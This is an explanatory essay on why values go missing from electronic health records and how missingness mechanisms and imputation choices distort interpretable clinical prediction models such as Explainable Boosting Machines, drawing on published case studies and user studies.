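# Missing data in clinical records and the trustworthiness of interpretable models

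## Why values are missing from health records

An electronic health record is the file a hospital or medical practice keeps of a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, vital signs, laboratory results and notes. Hospitals adopted these systems to document care and bill for it. Researchers now also use the records to train models that predict a patient's risk, such as the chance of dying within three years. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* reports that missing values frequently outnumber observed ones. A laboratory result is in the record only if someone ordered the test, the patient showed up for it and the result reached the file. A missing value therefore often carries some information about both the patient and the people and institutions providing care.

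Missing values cause particular trouble for interpretable models, meaning models whose whole calculation a person can inspect. A doctor who sees that such a model links a certain cholesterol level to low risk will probably take this as a fact about cholesterol, though it may partly reflect who gets a cholesterol test. Model builders have three main ways to cope: they fill in missing values with estimates, include whether a value is missing as an input, or build models that seldom need those values. The right choice depends largely on why the values are missing.

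### From the order to the stored number

A patient has a cholesterol level whether or not anyone measures it, but some other values in a health record exist only if a test takes place. *Analysis of Missingness Scenarios for Observational Health Data* (Zamanian, von Kleist and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from patient to dataset into three steps: somebody observes the value, a person or device records it, and an analyst retrieves it and keeps it in the dataset. If any step fails, the entry ends up empty. The paper lists ten ways this happens in clinics and hospitals.

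Hospitals have test results only for people who come in. Healthy people seldom do, and some people die before they arrive, so the data are sparse at both extremes of health. Poverty can also keep people away. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations on documenting medical data, gives the example of people who cannot afford to travel to an appointment.

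A value may be missing because the doctor did not order the test. According to Zamanian and colleagues, a doctor forms a first impression from inexpensive observations such as symptoms and vital signs, then orders further tests based on how much they would add to the diagnosis, their expense, the time they would take and the harm they could cause. A young man with a sprained wrist gets no cholesterol test because the result would not change his care. Doctors may also order fewer tests for patients who seem well. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* cites work in which doctors were less likely to order a white blood cell count for patients who were doing well. Sometimes doctors follow a protocol instead of their own judgement, as when a hospital runs the same basic blood tests on everyone it admits.

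A value may also be missing because the doctor wanted a test but the insurer refused to pay, the equipment was out of service, or the patient was afraid of needles. Doctors also order tests at different rates for different groups. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* reports that Black patients discharged from US emergency departments were less likely than White patients with the same kinds of diagnosis to have had the associated tests. The gap was smaller for patients kept in for observation, and the comparison found none among inpatients. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, warn that such differences can bias models trained on whatever results are available.

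Even when a nurse draws the blood, the result can still be missing from the data. Staff may forget to enter it, write it illegibly, or type an impossible number that an analyst later deletes. The analyst may also drop a patient who has too few results.

A value can also be missing because it was recorded at another hospital. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* (Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) linked the records of 246,128 volunteers in a large US research programme to their insurance claims for 2011 to 2021. It counted diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions by month, and 59.4% of this activity fell in months for which only one of the two sources showed any. Some of this mismatch arises because claims leave out services that nobody bills for. But the programme usually receives records only from the institution that enrolled the volunteer, so it misses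 much of the care given elsewhere. A similar problem exists in England, even with a public health service. *Extent of Digital Health Fragmentation and Potential Implications for Antimicrobial Prescribing*, a review, reports that 26% of patients who went to hospital repeatedly within a year between 2013 and 2015 attended more than one hospital trust.

The combined effect of these causes varies greatly from one measurement to another. In *Prediction Modeling From an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index With Informatively Missing Biomarkers*, Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich (2026) extracted ten measurements for 707 adults new to primary care at a hospital in North Carolina. They name both ordering decisions and insurance approval as sources of the gaps.

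| Measurement | Patients with no value |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 0% |
| Body mass index | under 1% |
| Albumin | 21% |
| Total cholesterol | 29% |
| Haemoglobin A1C (long-term blood sugar) | 57% |
| C-reactive protein (inflammation) | 99% |

Staff take blood pressure at nearly every visit, but they measure C-reactive protein only when someone specifically requests it. Values also tend to be missing in groups. Every patient without a triglyceride result also lacked a cholesterol result, because one blood test yields both. Ten measurements could be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, but only 16 occurred among these patients.

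The meaning of a missing value also depends on the test. Doctors measure lactate, an acid that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen, mostly when they fear shock or severe infection, so a missing result usually means they weren't worried about either. Cholesterol is measured at routine check-ups, so a middle-aged patient without a result may skip check-ups or be so ill that long-term heart risk is no longer a priority.

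### The mask and the three mechanisms

Statisticians describe missing values with a list of yes/no entries called the missingness mask. Let $X = (X_1, \dots, X_d)$ be the patient's full set of values, including those that nobody measured, and let $Y$ be the outcome, such as death within three years. The mask is $M = (M_1, \dots, M_d)$, with $M_j = 1$ if value $j$ is missing and $0$ if it is present. (Some papers, including Zamanian and colleagues', use an indicator $R$ with the opposite coding.) The mask splits $X$ into an observed part $X_{obs}$ and a missing part $X_{mis}$. The missingness mechanism is the process that produces the blanks, expressed as the probability of the mask given the patient's values and outcome, $P(M \mid X, Y)$.

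In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin sorted the mechanisms that cause missing data into classes that are still standard. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) describes them roughly as follows.

Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the mask has nothing to do with the patient:

$$P(M \mid X, Y) = P(M)$$

If a laboratory drops one tube in every five hundred, the lost results are missing completely at random, so the patients who still have results are a fair sample of all patients.

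Values are missing at random (MAR) if the mask depends only on things that are in the record:

$$P(M \mid X, Y) = P(M \mid X_{obs})$$

The term "missing at random" (MAR) can mislead, since the values may not be missing randomly at all. If a clinic records every patient's age but measures cholesterol in all patients over 40 and no one else, the missing cholesterol values are MAR. The patients with results are older than the rest, but an analyst can see this from the recorded ages and allow for it.

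Values are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for the observed data. *MissHDD* (2025) gives the example of patients with very high blood pressure or glucose, who tend not to return for follow-up, so high readings are more likely to be missing. A doctor's unrecorded impression has the same effect. Suppose a doctor orders a lactate test because a patient looks grey and clammy, but nobody enters the patient's appearance in a field that a model can use. The chance that the lactate value is missing then depends on the lactate level in a way that no recorded variable explains.

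Zamanian and colleagues give a toy example of four patients whose true values are 2, 3, 4 and 7. If the 7 is missing, the average of the available values is 3, but the true average is 4. If the fourth patient's value had instead been 3, the record would look exactly the same and the average of 3 would be right. Analysts therefore generally cannot test the choice between MAR and MNAR from the data alone and have to argue for it from knowledge of the clinic. The argument that all missing values in hospital data are MAR is weak. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* calls that assumption generally implausible and points to evidence that several mechanisms operate in the same record, such as a dropped tube, an age rule and a clinical hunch.

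### When a blank is a clue

Rubin's classes describe how the mask relates to the values, whereas someone building a prediction model wants to know whether the mask is related to the outcome. If it is, the missingness is informative. For example, an emergency department patient who had no lactate test is less likely to die than one who had the test, because a competent clinician assessed the patient and saw no need for it.

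The two questions are connected, and a short calculation shows how. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the outcome given the observed values and the mask is proportional to $P(Y \mid X_{obs})$ multiplied by the probability of the mask given $Y$ and $X_{obs}$. Under MAR, as defined above, that second factor depends on $X_{obs}$ alone, so it is the same whether or not the patient dies, and it cancels:

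$$P(Y \mid X_{obs}, M) = P(Y \mid X_{obs})$$

In the clinic with the age rule, a missing cholesterol value implies that the patient is 40 or younger, but the record already contains the patient's age, so the blank adds nothing. A blank adds information only when MAR fails, meaning that the people who ordered the tests knew or guessed things that the recorded values do not capture. *Marformer* (2026), which is about a model for predicting missing values, concludes that a prediction should treat the pattern of blanks as one more observation. It adds that in the MNAR case, one cannot predict the missing values correctly without also knowing something about why they are missing.

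Medical statisticians often focus on which data are present rather than which are missing, and call the phenomenon informative presence. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) defines it as occurring when the presence or absence of a patient's data at a given time carries information about that patient's health. In the paper's example, one person has a single blood pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its peak, while another has no readings and had normal pressure throughout. The paper uses a separate term, informative observation, for the same phenomenon over time, where the timing and frequency of measurements carry the information. Its example is two intensive-care patients, one with many glucose measurements and one with few. The patient whom staff measured often had higher and more erratic glucose.

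They also make a conceptual point that I think the word "missing" tends to hide.

Statistically, informative presence implies that values are missing not at random (MNAR). It differs from ordinary missing data, in which someone meant to collect a value and failed, because nobody intended to measure anything at that visit.

### Blanks that do not look like blanks

A missing laboratory result leaves an empty field, but a missing diagnosis can look the same as a diagnosis the patient never received. When analysts turn records into a table, they usually give each diagnosis code a column and enter 1 if the code appears in the patient's file and 0 if it does not. A 0 under diabetes may mean that the patient has no such diagnosis, or that a doctor diagnosed diabetes but did not enter the code or entered it in a system that does not share its data. Han, Nassar and colleagues (2026) describe this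 problem in *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records* and call such gaps "unknown unknowns", in contrast to known unknowns such as an empty laboratory field.

Each additional zero doubles the number of possible readings. Two zeros allow four (both diseases absent, either one unrecorded, or both unrecorded), ten allow 1,024, and a table of this kind can have around a thousand codes. The mask $M$ is unknown, so the only evidence about whether a 0 is correct is circumstantial. For example, a 0 under diabetes looks suspicious if the codes for obesity and high glucose are both 1, but not if the patient's record is otherwise clean. Han and colleagues train a neural network to make such inferences, assuming that every 1 is correct.

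*Methodological issues of the electronic health records' use*, a literature review, notes that staff tend to record the symptoms and accompanying illnesses they find and leave everything else blank. As a result, the entry is the same whether a patient didn't have a symptom, had one that nobody documented, or was never asked about it.

For some conditions, most cases go unrecorded. *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness* collects studies that compared general practice records with a diagnostic interview. In a Dutch study of 816 patients, the records identified 16.5% of the patients who had an anxiety disorder according to the interview. In a Catalan study of 666 patients, the figure was 32%. False positives were much rarer. The Dutch records were correct for 97.2% of the patients without the disorder, which gives some support to trusting a recorded diagnosis more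 than the absence of one.

Analysts can create the same problem by accident. Weavil and colleagues used an index of bodily stress that counts how many of ten measurements are unhealthy. If an analyst adds up only the unhealthy results, a missing test counts as zero, the same as a normal result, so patients with more missing tests tend to look healthier.

### Measurement follows illness

The largest direct test of this argument about how clinics work is *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018). The study covered all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in a year and examined how 272 kinds of laboratory test related to survival three years later. It separated the result of each test from the circumstances of the order: the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind.

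The first analysis considered only whether a test was ordered, not its result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, the presence of an order was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients with an order were more likely to die, as one would expect if doctors test people who seem ill. For the other 22, which include cholesterol and other tests that the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups, patients with an order were less likely to die. An order can therefore indicate higher or lower risk, depending on the test.

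They then compared how well test results and test timing predicted survival. They could build models using two consecutive tests for 210 kinds of test, and for 174 of those either the result or the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of the 174 (68%). White blood cell counts show how this can happen. Three-year survival was 85.4% for patients with a normal count at 4 am, compared with 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors do not generally order blood tests at 4 am unless they are worried about the patient, and that worry predicted survival better than the count did.

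This study shows that in raw hospital data, the decision to measure is often about as good a predictor as the measurement. People often cite it for the stronger claim that timing beats results, but the result did better for 56 tests, including lactate and cholesterol. The advantage of timing also depends heavily on the interval between two tests. When Agniel and colleagues used one test per patient, so that there was no interval, the best single predictor was the result or its high/low flag for 126 kinds of test and the hour or day for 118. The models were also deliberately crude and contained no diagnoses or drugs, so timing could stand in for much that a fuller model would include directly. Being an inpatient explained part of the effect of the hour but not all of it, and some blood values do vary over the day.

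*Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined whether sicker patients have more data in their records. It measured health by the risk class that an anaesthetist assigns after examining the patient before an operation, because a measure taken from the record would have made the argument circular. The classes ran from 1 (a normal healthy patient) to 4 (severe disease that is a constant threat to life). For 10,000 patients in New York, the study counted the days with laboratory results in the year before the anaesthetic. With age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission held constant, patients in class 2 had 1.47 times as many such days as those in class 1, patients in class 3 had 3.38 times as many, and patients in class 4 had 5.05 times as many. A quarter of the sample (25.2%) had no laboratory results.

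The measure is not perfectly independent, since anaesthetists also read the record and may order tests when it leaves them unsure, but a gradient this steep is hard to explain by that alone. Because of this gradient, the common research practice of keeping only patients with enough data removes healthy people along with the blanks. The more recent *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* finds the same pattern in a narrower population. It lists among its sources of bias that testing becomes more frequent as the disease gets worse, and that doctors often order tests because they already suspect something.

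### Models that a person can read

Two kinds of interpretable model will serve as examples. A generalized additive model (GAM) computes a score by adding up separate contributions, one for each input:

$$\log \frac{P(Y=1 \mid X)}{1 - P(Y=1 \mid X)} = \beta_0 + f_1(X_1) + f_2(X_2) + \dots + f_d(X_d)$$

The left side is the log-odds of the outcome, a rescaled version of the risk. Each $f_j$ is a shape function, a curve that shows how much each value of input $j$ adds to or subtracts from the score. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is ordinary logistic regression. Agniel and colleagues used GAMs because a straight line cannot represent a test like the white blood cell count, where very low and very high values are both bad signs. A doctor checks a GAM by looking at the curves one at a time.

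A decision tree asks questions in order. Here is an invented one for the risk of dying in hospital:

1. If lactate is above 4, the risk is 30%.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is over 75, the risk is 12%.
3. Otherwise, the risk is 3%.

Both models are easy to follow, but neither defines what to do when the lactate value is missing. The equation has no value for $f_j(\text{blank})$, and a blank can't be compared with the threshold of 4. Someone has to add a rule for missing values, and that rule becomes part of the model.

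Two common measures of a model's performance are discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure of it is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), also called the c-statistic. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and actual rates, so about 12% of patients with a 12% predicted risk of death should die. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every predicted risk in a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged but makes every prediction wrong by a factor of two.

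Among the stress-index models of Weavil and colleagues, the logistic regressions that used a single summary index predicted hospital admission not much better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.60 or 0.61 on patients held out from training. Their average prediction was about right, but their calibration slopes were between 0.77 and 0.81 instead of the ideal 1, which means the predictions were too high for patients at high predicted risk and too low for those at low predicted risk.

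### Missing in training, missing in use

A value can be missing from the data used to train a model or from the record of a patient for whom a doctor wants a prediction. Most prediction models require a value for every input, so, as Sisk and colleagues note, developers who fill in missing values usually have to do so in both cases. In the training data, the outcome is known and it is too late to order a missing test. When a doctor uses the model, the outcome is not yet known, but the missing result may still arrive from the laboratory, or the doctor can order the test.

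The process that leaves values missing can also differ between training and use. A missingness shift is any difference between $P_{train}(M \mid X)$, the process behind the missing values in the training data, and $P_{use}(M \mid X)$, the process where the model is used. Zamanian and colleagues imagine a model that predicts, at discharge, how a patient will be doing six months later. If nobody changes how they order tests, the two processes are the same. If the hospital starts requiring a certain test for every patient before discharge, results that were often missing in training are no longer missing. A subtler shift occurs if a test becomes cheaper and doctors order it more freely, so that a missing result becomes unusual.

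Using a model can itself change which values are missing. Many clinical prediction models require doctors to collect every input. The developer trains the model on patients whose doctors chose which tests to order, but doctors then use it on patients who get a test because the model includes it as an input.

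## What missing values do to a model that people can read

Before training a GAM, someone has to replace each missing value with a number, such as 0, the average of the recorded values, or an estimate from a second model. This choice affects the GAM's shape functions, and people can sometimes see what went wrong by looking at those curves. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports two clear cases, one in a model of death from pneumonia and the other in a model of death in intensive care. In both, one curve was badly wrong about a group of patients, but the error barely showed in the model's overall accuracy.

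### Explainable Boosting Machines

Chen and colleagues used the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a GAM that learns its curves from decision trees. Training starts with every curve flat at zero. The algorithm takes one input, say age, and fits a very small tree that uses only age to predict the model's remaining errors. It adds a fraction of that tree's output to the age curve, so the trees for age add up to one curve. It then moves on to the next input, and cycles through the inputs many times. The software repeats this on random samples of the patients and averages the results.

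The finished curve is a staircase. The software divides the values of input $j$ into bins and gives each bin a score:

$$f_j(x_j) = \sum_k \theta_{j,k} \cdot \mathbf{1}\{b_{j,k} < x_j \le b_{j,k+1}\}$$

Here $b_{j,k}$ and $b_{j,k+1}$ are the edges of bin $k$, and $\theta_{j,k}$ is its score in log-odds. The software shifts each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, so a positive score means above-average risk. An EBM can also include a few functions of two inputs, which people view as heatmaps.

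Older GAMs usually used smooth curves, which blur sudden changes in the data. An EBM's staircase-shaped curves can follow those changes, which tends to make EBMs more accurate but also makes them good at reproducing oddities in the data.

### A normal heart rate that seems dangerous

In the pneumonia model, the heart-rate curve was high for very slow heart rates (10 to 30 beats per minute) and very fast ones (125 to 200), as a doctor would expect. But the model also added a constant 0.22 to the score of anyone with a heart rate between 38 and 125, a range that includes nearly every healthy adult at rest.

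No patient in the dataset had a recorded heart rate between 38 and 125. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, and the dataset stored those blanks as 0. Chen and colleagues explain that clinicians often skip a measurement they expect to be normal, or take it and don't write it down. The patients with normal heart rates were therefore all at zero, where the curve had its lowest score, −0.04.

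The 0.22 comes from the patients on either side of the gap, whose heart rates were abnormal. A tree can learn where to put a boundary, and what score to give each side, only from the data it has, and this data had no heart rates between 38 and 125.

The patients at zero are healthy, but their score is only −0.04 because scores are centred on an average of zero and these patients are nearly the whole population. If 91% of patients score −0.04, the other 9% must average about +0.40. A recorded rate of 80 scores 0.22, which is 0.26 higher in log-odds, so a patient with that rate would get about 30% higher odds of death than an otherwise identical patient with a blank.

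Testing the model on held-out patients from the same dataset would not reveal this, because their normal heart rates are zeros too. As long as staff keep leaving normal rates out, the model's predictions may be accurate. They could become unreliable if a hospital starts recording every patient's heart rate, for instance from a bedside monitor, because the healthy majority would then have values in a range where the training data had no patients.

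Chen and colleagues expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to make much the same mistake on these data, though a Bayesian model with a strong prior assumption about normal heart rates might avoid it. They report that previous users of the dataset had not noticed the problem.

### Healthy patients hidden at the average

The P/F ratio is the pressure of oxygen in a patient's arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A low ratio means the lungs are working badly. In MIMIC-II, a public intensive-care database, 60% of patients had no P/F ratio recorded. According to Chen and colleagues, clinicians can pinch a fingertip and watch how fast the colour returns, and if it returns quickly they don't measure the ratio.

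The dataset used the mean of the recorded ratios, 323.6, for every missing value. The resulting curve of predicted risk sloped down from high at low ratios to low near 1,000, but at about 323 it dropped suddenly to roughly the level of the healthiest patients, then jumped back up.

For example, suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 600 have a filled-in ratio and a 5% risk of death, and four have a measured ratio very close to 323 and a 20% risk. The bin around 323 contains all 604, with 30.8 expected deaths, so its average risk is 5.1%. The model gives everyone in the bin about that risk, which is right for the 600 but only about a quarter of the true risk for the four.

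This also explains why accuracy hardly suffers. The model is wrong about 0.4% of the patients and right about the large group that shares their bin. The plunge even helps the model, because 323.6 works as a code for "not measured". But a seriously ill patient can also have a real measurement of 323.6, so Chen and colleagues recommend using an impossible value such as −1 instead.

The paper treats ratios near 1,000 as healthy, but a person with healthy lungs breathing ordinary air has an arterial oxygen pressure of about 100 mmHg and breathes 21% oxygen, which gives a ratio of roughly 475. The argument about 323 still holds, because 323 is well below both figures, but the correction matters more for the paper's next finding.

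### Why better imputation affected more patients

Filling every blank with one number is crude, so Chen and colleagues also tried two methods that estimate each missing value from the patient's other measurements. One uses random forests (large collections of decision trees), and the other uses nearest neighbours (averaging the values of the most similar patients). Both methods mixed healthy patients with ill ones over a much wider range of values, rather than all at 323.

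Both methods can learn only from patients with a recorded ratio, who are mostly the ones the doctors worried about, so they gave the unmeasured patients ratios well below 1,000, where the ill patients' measurements lie. These low-risk patients lowered the curve for ratios anywhere between 0 and 800, whereas filling in the mean had distorted it only near 323. Ill patients across the wider range would look safer than they were.

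If healthy lungs give a ratio nearer 475 than 1,000, some of these estimates were less wrong than Chen and colleagues concluded. But they also ran a check that does not depend on knowing the true ratios. *Interpretable Missing Values in Healthcare*, the appendix to their paper, explains how they added a large constant to every imputed value so that imputed and measured values could not overlap. The EBM then learned a separate curve for each group, and they subtracted the constant to draw both curves on the same axis. At the same P/F ratio, patients with an imputed value had a much lower risk than patients with a measured one, so no single curve can be right for both groups.

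The two methods also produced many small spikes in the curve for urea, a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys. A model restricted to smooth curves would not have these spikes, but it could still mix the two groups.

Imputation causes related problems for models that people cannot read directly. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) examines Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. It finds that the imputation method that gives the best predictions does not necessarily preserve these explanations best.

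### Which curve an expert can edit

Because an EBM adds up separate curves, a person can edit one curve without retraining the model. In the pneumonia model, Chen and colleagues replaced the raised section between 38 and 125 with a flat line at about the score for a heart rate of zero. No training patient had a recorded heart rate in that range, so the edit changed no existing prediction. It has about the same effect as replacing each missing heart rate with a random value from that range and retraining the model.

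The edit assumes that the 91% had normal hearts. If some of the blanks came from patients whose heart rate nobody had time to record, the score at zero is an average over different kinds of patients, and the edit applies that average to people whose hearts really are normal.

The same correction fails for the P/F ratio. The curve has a single score at 323, which applies to both the low-risk unmeasured patients and the higher-risk measured ones. Raising it to correct the prediction for the measured patients would make the prediction wrong for the unmeasured patients, who make up 60% of the dataset. The analyst has to separate the groups before training, using a sentinel code or a model with its own terms for missingness, such as the one in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024).

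*GAM Changer* (2021) introduces a tool that makes editing easy by letting users drag and redraw a model's curves on a screen. In its main example, a doctor replaces an uneven stretch of the pneumonia risk curve between the ages of 81 and 87 with a gradual rise. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), seven data scientists who already built GAMs at work tried the tool. The study tested whether people could use it, so it doesn't show how often an expert's edit makes a model safer.

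### Tests that use the curves

Chen and colleagues also developed ways to find missing-data problems without visual inspection. One tests whether values are missing completely at random (MCAR). The analyst gives blanks a sentinel code, which puts them in their own bin, and trains the EBM. Under MCAR, patients with blanks have the same average risk as everyone else, so their bin should score zero. An EBM for a yes/no outcome is equivalent to a logistic regression on the bins, so they use a Wald test, which divides the bin's estimated score by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

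They compared it with the standard test, Little's test, on intensive-care data from which they had deleted patients' ages by known rules. Each figure below is the share of 200 datasets in which the test rejected MCAR at the 5% level.

| Ages missing | MCAR true: Little's test | MCAR true: EBM test | MCAR false: Little's test | MCAR false: EBM test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 8.0% | 100% | 91.0% |
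| 20% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 100% | 88.5% |
| 30% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 89.0% |

Little's test gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as a test at the 5% level should, and it caught every dataset in which MCAR was false. Chen and colleagues stress that their EBM test gave fewer false alarms when 20% or 30% of ages were missing, but it missed about one in ten of the datasets in which MCAR was false. On these numbers Little's test looks better. The advantage of the EBM test is that people can see on the curve what it found.

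The EBM version also checks for something narrower than MCAR, closer to informative missingness, because the missing-value bin's score reflects only the outcome the model predicts. If doctors skip a test in young patients, and neither the test nor age is related to that outcome, the bin can score zero even though the values are not missing completely at random.

The standard errors in Chen and colleagues' test are another weak point. The test assumes that the errors in an ordinary EBM's curves are approximately normally distributed. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that these curves are single best estimates, and that the usual way of estimating their uncertainty, retraining on resampled data, has only a heuristic justification. They prove that the errors approach a normal distribution when training averages the trees instead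 of summing them, as it does in an ordinary EBM.

Still, the test did detect an effect of missing values in US records of births and infant deaths. In 2013, 10% of the records came from areas using an old birth certificate that had no question about the father's education. In other areas the form included the question, but some people declined to answer. Infants whose parents declined had a slightly raised risk, while infants from the areas with the old form had a risk slightly below average. The score for those areas should have been zero if they were like the rest of the country, but the test showed that it was not. The same was true of the mother's smoking, where refusing to answer went with clearly higher risk. An analyst who stored both kinds of blank under one code would have averaged two opposite effects.

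To find harmful mean imputation automatically, Chen and colleagues use the fact that filling blanks with the mean leaves the mean where it was. They therefore know exactly which bin to check. For each bin they compute how sharply the curve bends there, which for bins of equal width is proportional to

$$f_{k+1} - 2f_k + f_{k-1}$$

where $f_k$ is the score of bin $k$. A lone spike or dip gives an extreme value. An outlier-detection algorithm then picks out the most extreme 5% or so of bins across all the curves, and the detector raises an alarm if a bin containing a mean is one of them.

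In the intensive-care data, the detector flagged 4 of 13 continuous inputs, including heart rate, where Chen and colleagues had missed a dip by eye. None of the inputs without missing values triggered it, which is reassuring, but nobody independently knew which imputations were harmful. The detector would miss the damage from imputing with random forests or nearest neighbours, which stretches over hundreds of units of the P/F ratio and needn't produce a spike at the mean.

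Their last tool predicts which values are missing. For each input with missing values, they trained an EBM on all the other inputs and whether the patient died. The AUC was above 0.84 for seven of the nine inputs and reached 0.99 for sodium. The curves showed that the best predictor of a missing sodium result was a missing result for bilirubin, which doctors measure to check the liver. A comprehensive panel of blood tests includes both, so a patient with a bilirubin result always has a sodium result too. But a basic panel includes sodium without bilirubin, so predicting whether bilirubin was missing worked much less well, with an AUC of 0.73.

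Other curves also made sense. Heart rate tended to be missing when blood pressure was, and urea was more often missing in patients with a normal temperature, perhaps because doctors saw no need to test them.

The main predictor of a missing sodium value is another missing value, from a test that the laboratory runs together with sodium. This does not explain why a doctor ordered neither test, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they take the AUC for sodium to mean that other observed variables almost fully explain why it is missing.

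Their experiments with artificial gaps also show that accurately predicting which values are missing does not identify the mechanism. With 30% of ages missing under a linear rule, the EBM correctly predicted whether age was missing for 90.8% of patients when the rule ignored age itself (MAR) and for 91.6% when it used age (MNAR). Under a quadratic rule with 10% missing, its accuracy was about 88%, slightly worse than always guessing that age was present.

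### Whether people notice the faults

The heart-rate case supports the usual argument for readable models, which is that they expose such faults, whereas a black box would learn them without anyone noticing. But Chen and colleagues are experts on EBMs who were looking for faults. An ordinary reader might see a plausible curve and trust the model more than they should.

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a systematic inspection of an EBM at a German hospital. The model predicted which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days. Two senior physicians and the model's developer spent four hours going through all 85 of its functions. They found problems with 33 and removed 18. Five of these involved a blood-clotting test that the hospital had begun to measure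 differently in 2019, a change the team spotted in histograms of the data.

However, the physicians noticed that they tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that they were more inclined to trust the algorithm when a curve was hard to interpret. The final model still assigned an increased risk to patients with no record of a breathing tube, and it had an unexplained peak in risk at age 60. The inspection barely changed accuracy, with an AUC of 0.680 afterwards, compared with 0.681 for the 80 single-input curves before it.

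Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted a fault much like the one in the P/F ratio. They took census data on income, chose 10% of the people with high incomes, and replaced their ages with 38, the average. This produced a large spike at 38. They gave 11 data scientists either a GAM or a black-box model with Shapley explanations and asked how age and income were related. Only four noticed anything wrong, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. One GAM user saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

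In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, about two thirds rated the model as ready to deploy. Roughly half of the respondents had seen charts with scrambled input names, which made the least important inputs appear the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it significantly less ready to deploy. However, people who used GAMs read the charts more accurately than those who used Shapley explanations, and they were more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled.

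A later experiment seems to weaken the case for readable models. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those who got charts from a GAM or from Shapley explanations spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without them, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not help either. The likely reason is that people stopped looking once they had an answer that seemed good enough.

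Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024), in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, surveyed clinicians from French trauma centres about three readable models for predicting shock from blood loss. Of the 55 responses, only 20 were complete. When the survey offered the average haemoglobin level in place of a patient's missing one, almost all of the 23 who answered said it made no difference to their decision. One said that each patient is unique and saw no point in an average.

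So clinicians may well object to mean imputation when they see it. But in the P/F case, someone had filled in the averages before training, and a doctor using the model would see only a risk curve. Clinicians' confidence was also an unreliable sign of correct interpretation in the survey. Of six clinicians confident about using logistic regression with a missing value, four interpreted it correctly.

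More recent work with clinicians mostly measures their opinions. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten physicians rated several kinds of explanation of heart-disease predictions and gave a chart of the most important inputs 4.5 out of 5 for clarity and usefulness, but a misleading chart can also be clear. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects the questions such studies use to measure trust, many of which just ask people whether they trust the system.

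*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* came closer. The study gave doctors faulty explanations in ten cases without telling them, and measured their confidence and the accuracy of their doses. But it created the faults by shuffling inputs and contributions at random, and experts checked that none resembled a plausible, if rare, clinical situation. The curves that Chen and colleagues got from random-forest imputation are dangerous because they look plausible. None of these studies planted a plausible fault and asked clinicians to find it.

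A reader who notices a jump or dip in a curve still has to work out its cause. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) shows that treatment can produce similar jumps and dips. In a later version of the same intensive-care database, the risk of death peaks at moderately high levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, and then falls at very high levels. Doctors start dialysis much more often at those levels, which probably explains the fall. A drop at a round number may therefore point to a treatment rule, while a drop at exactly the mean, like the one at 323.6, suggests imputation. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that equally accurate GAMs can learn contradictory curves from the same data, so readers can't use accuracy to choose between them.

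Readers also depend on what the software draws. InterpretML, the package that Chen and colleagues used, now handles missing values separately by default, so they are not hidden among real measurements. But an example in InterpretML's *EBM Internals* documentation produces the warning "Our visualizations do not currently display missing values." A doctor could therefore check every curve and not see the score the model gives to a missing value.

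## The case for filling in missing values

Imputation remains the standard advice in medical statistics, although it can distort a curve, as the intensive-care examples show. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, notes that experts usually recommend multiple imputation, which draws several estimates of each missing value instead of one.

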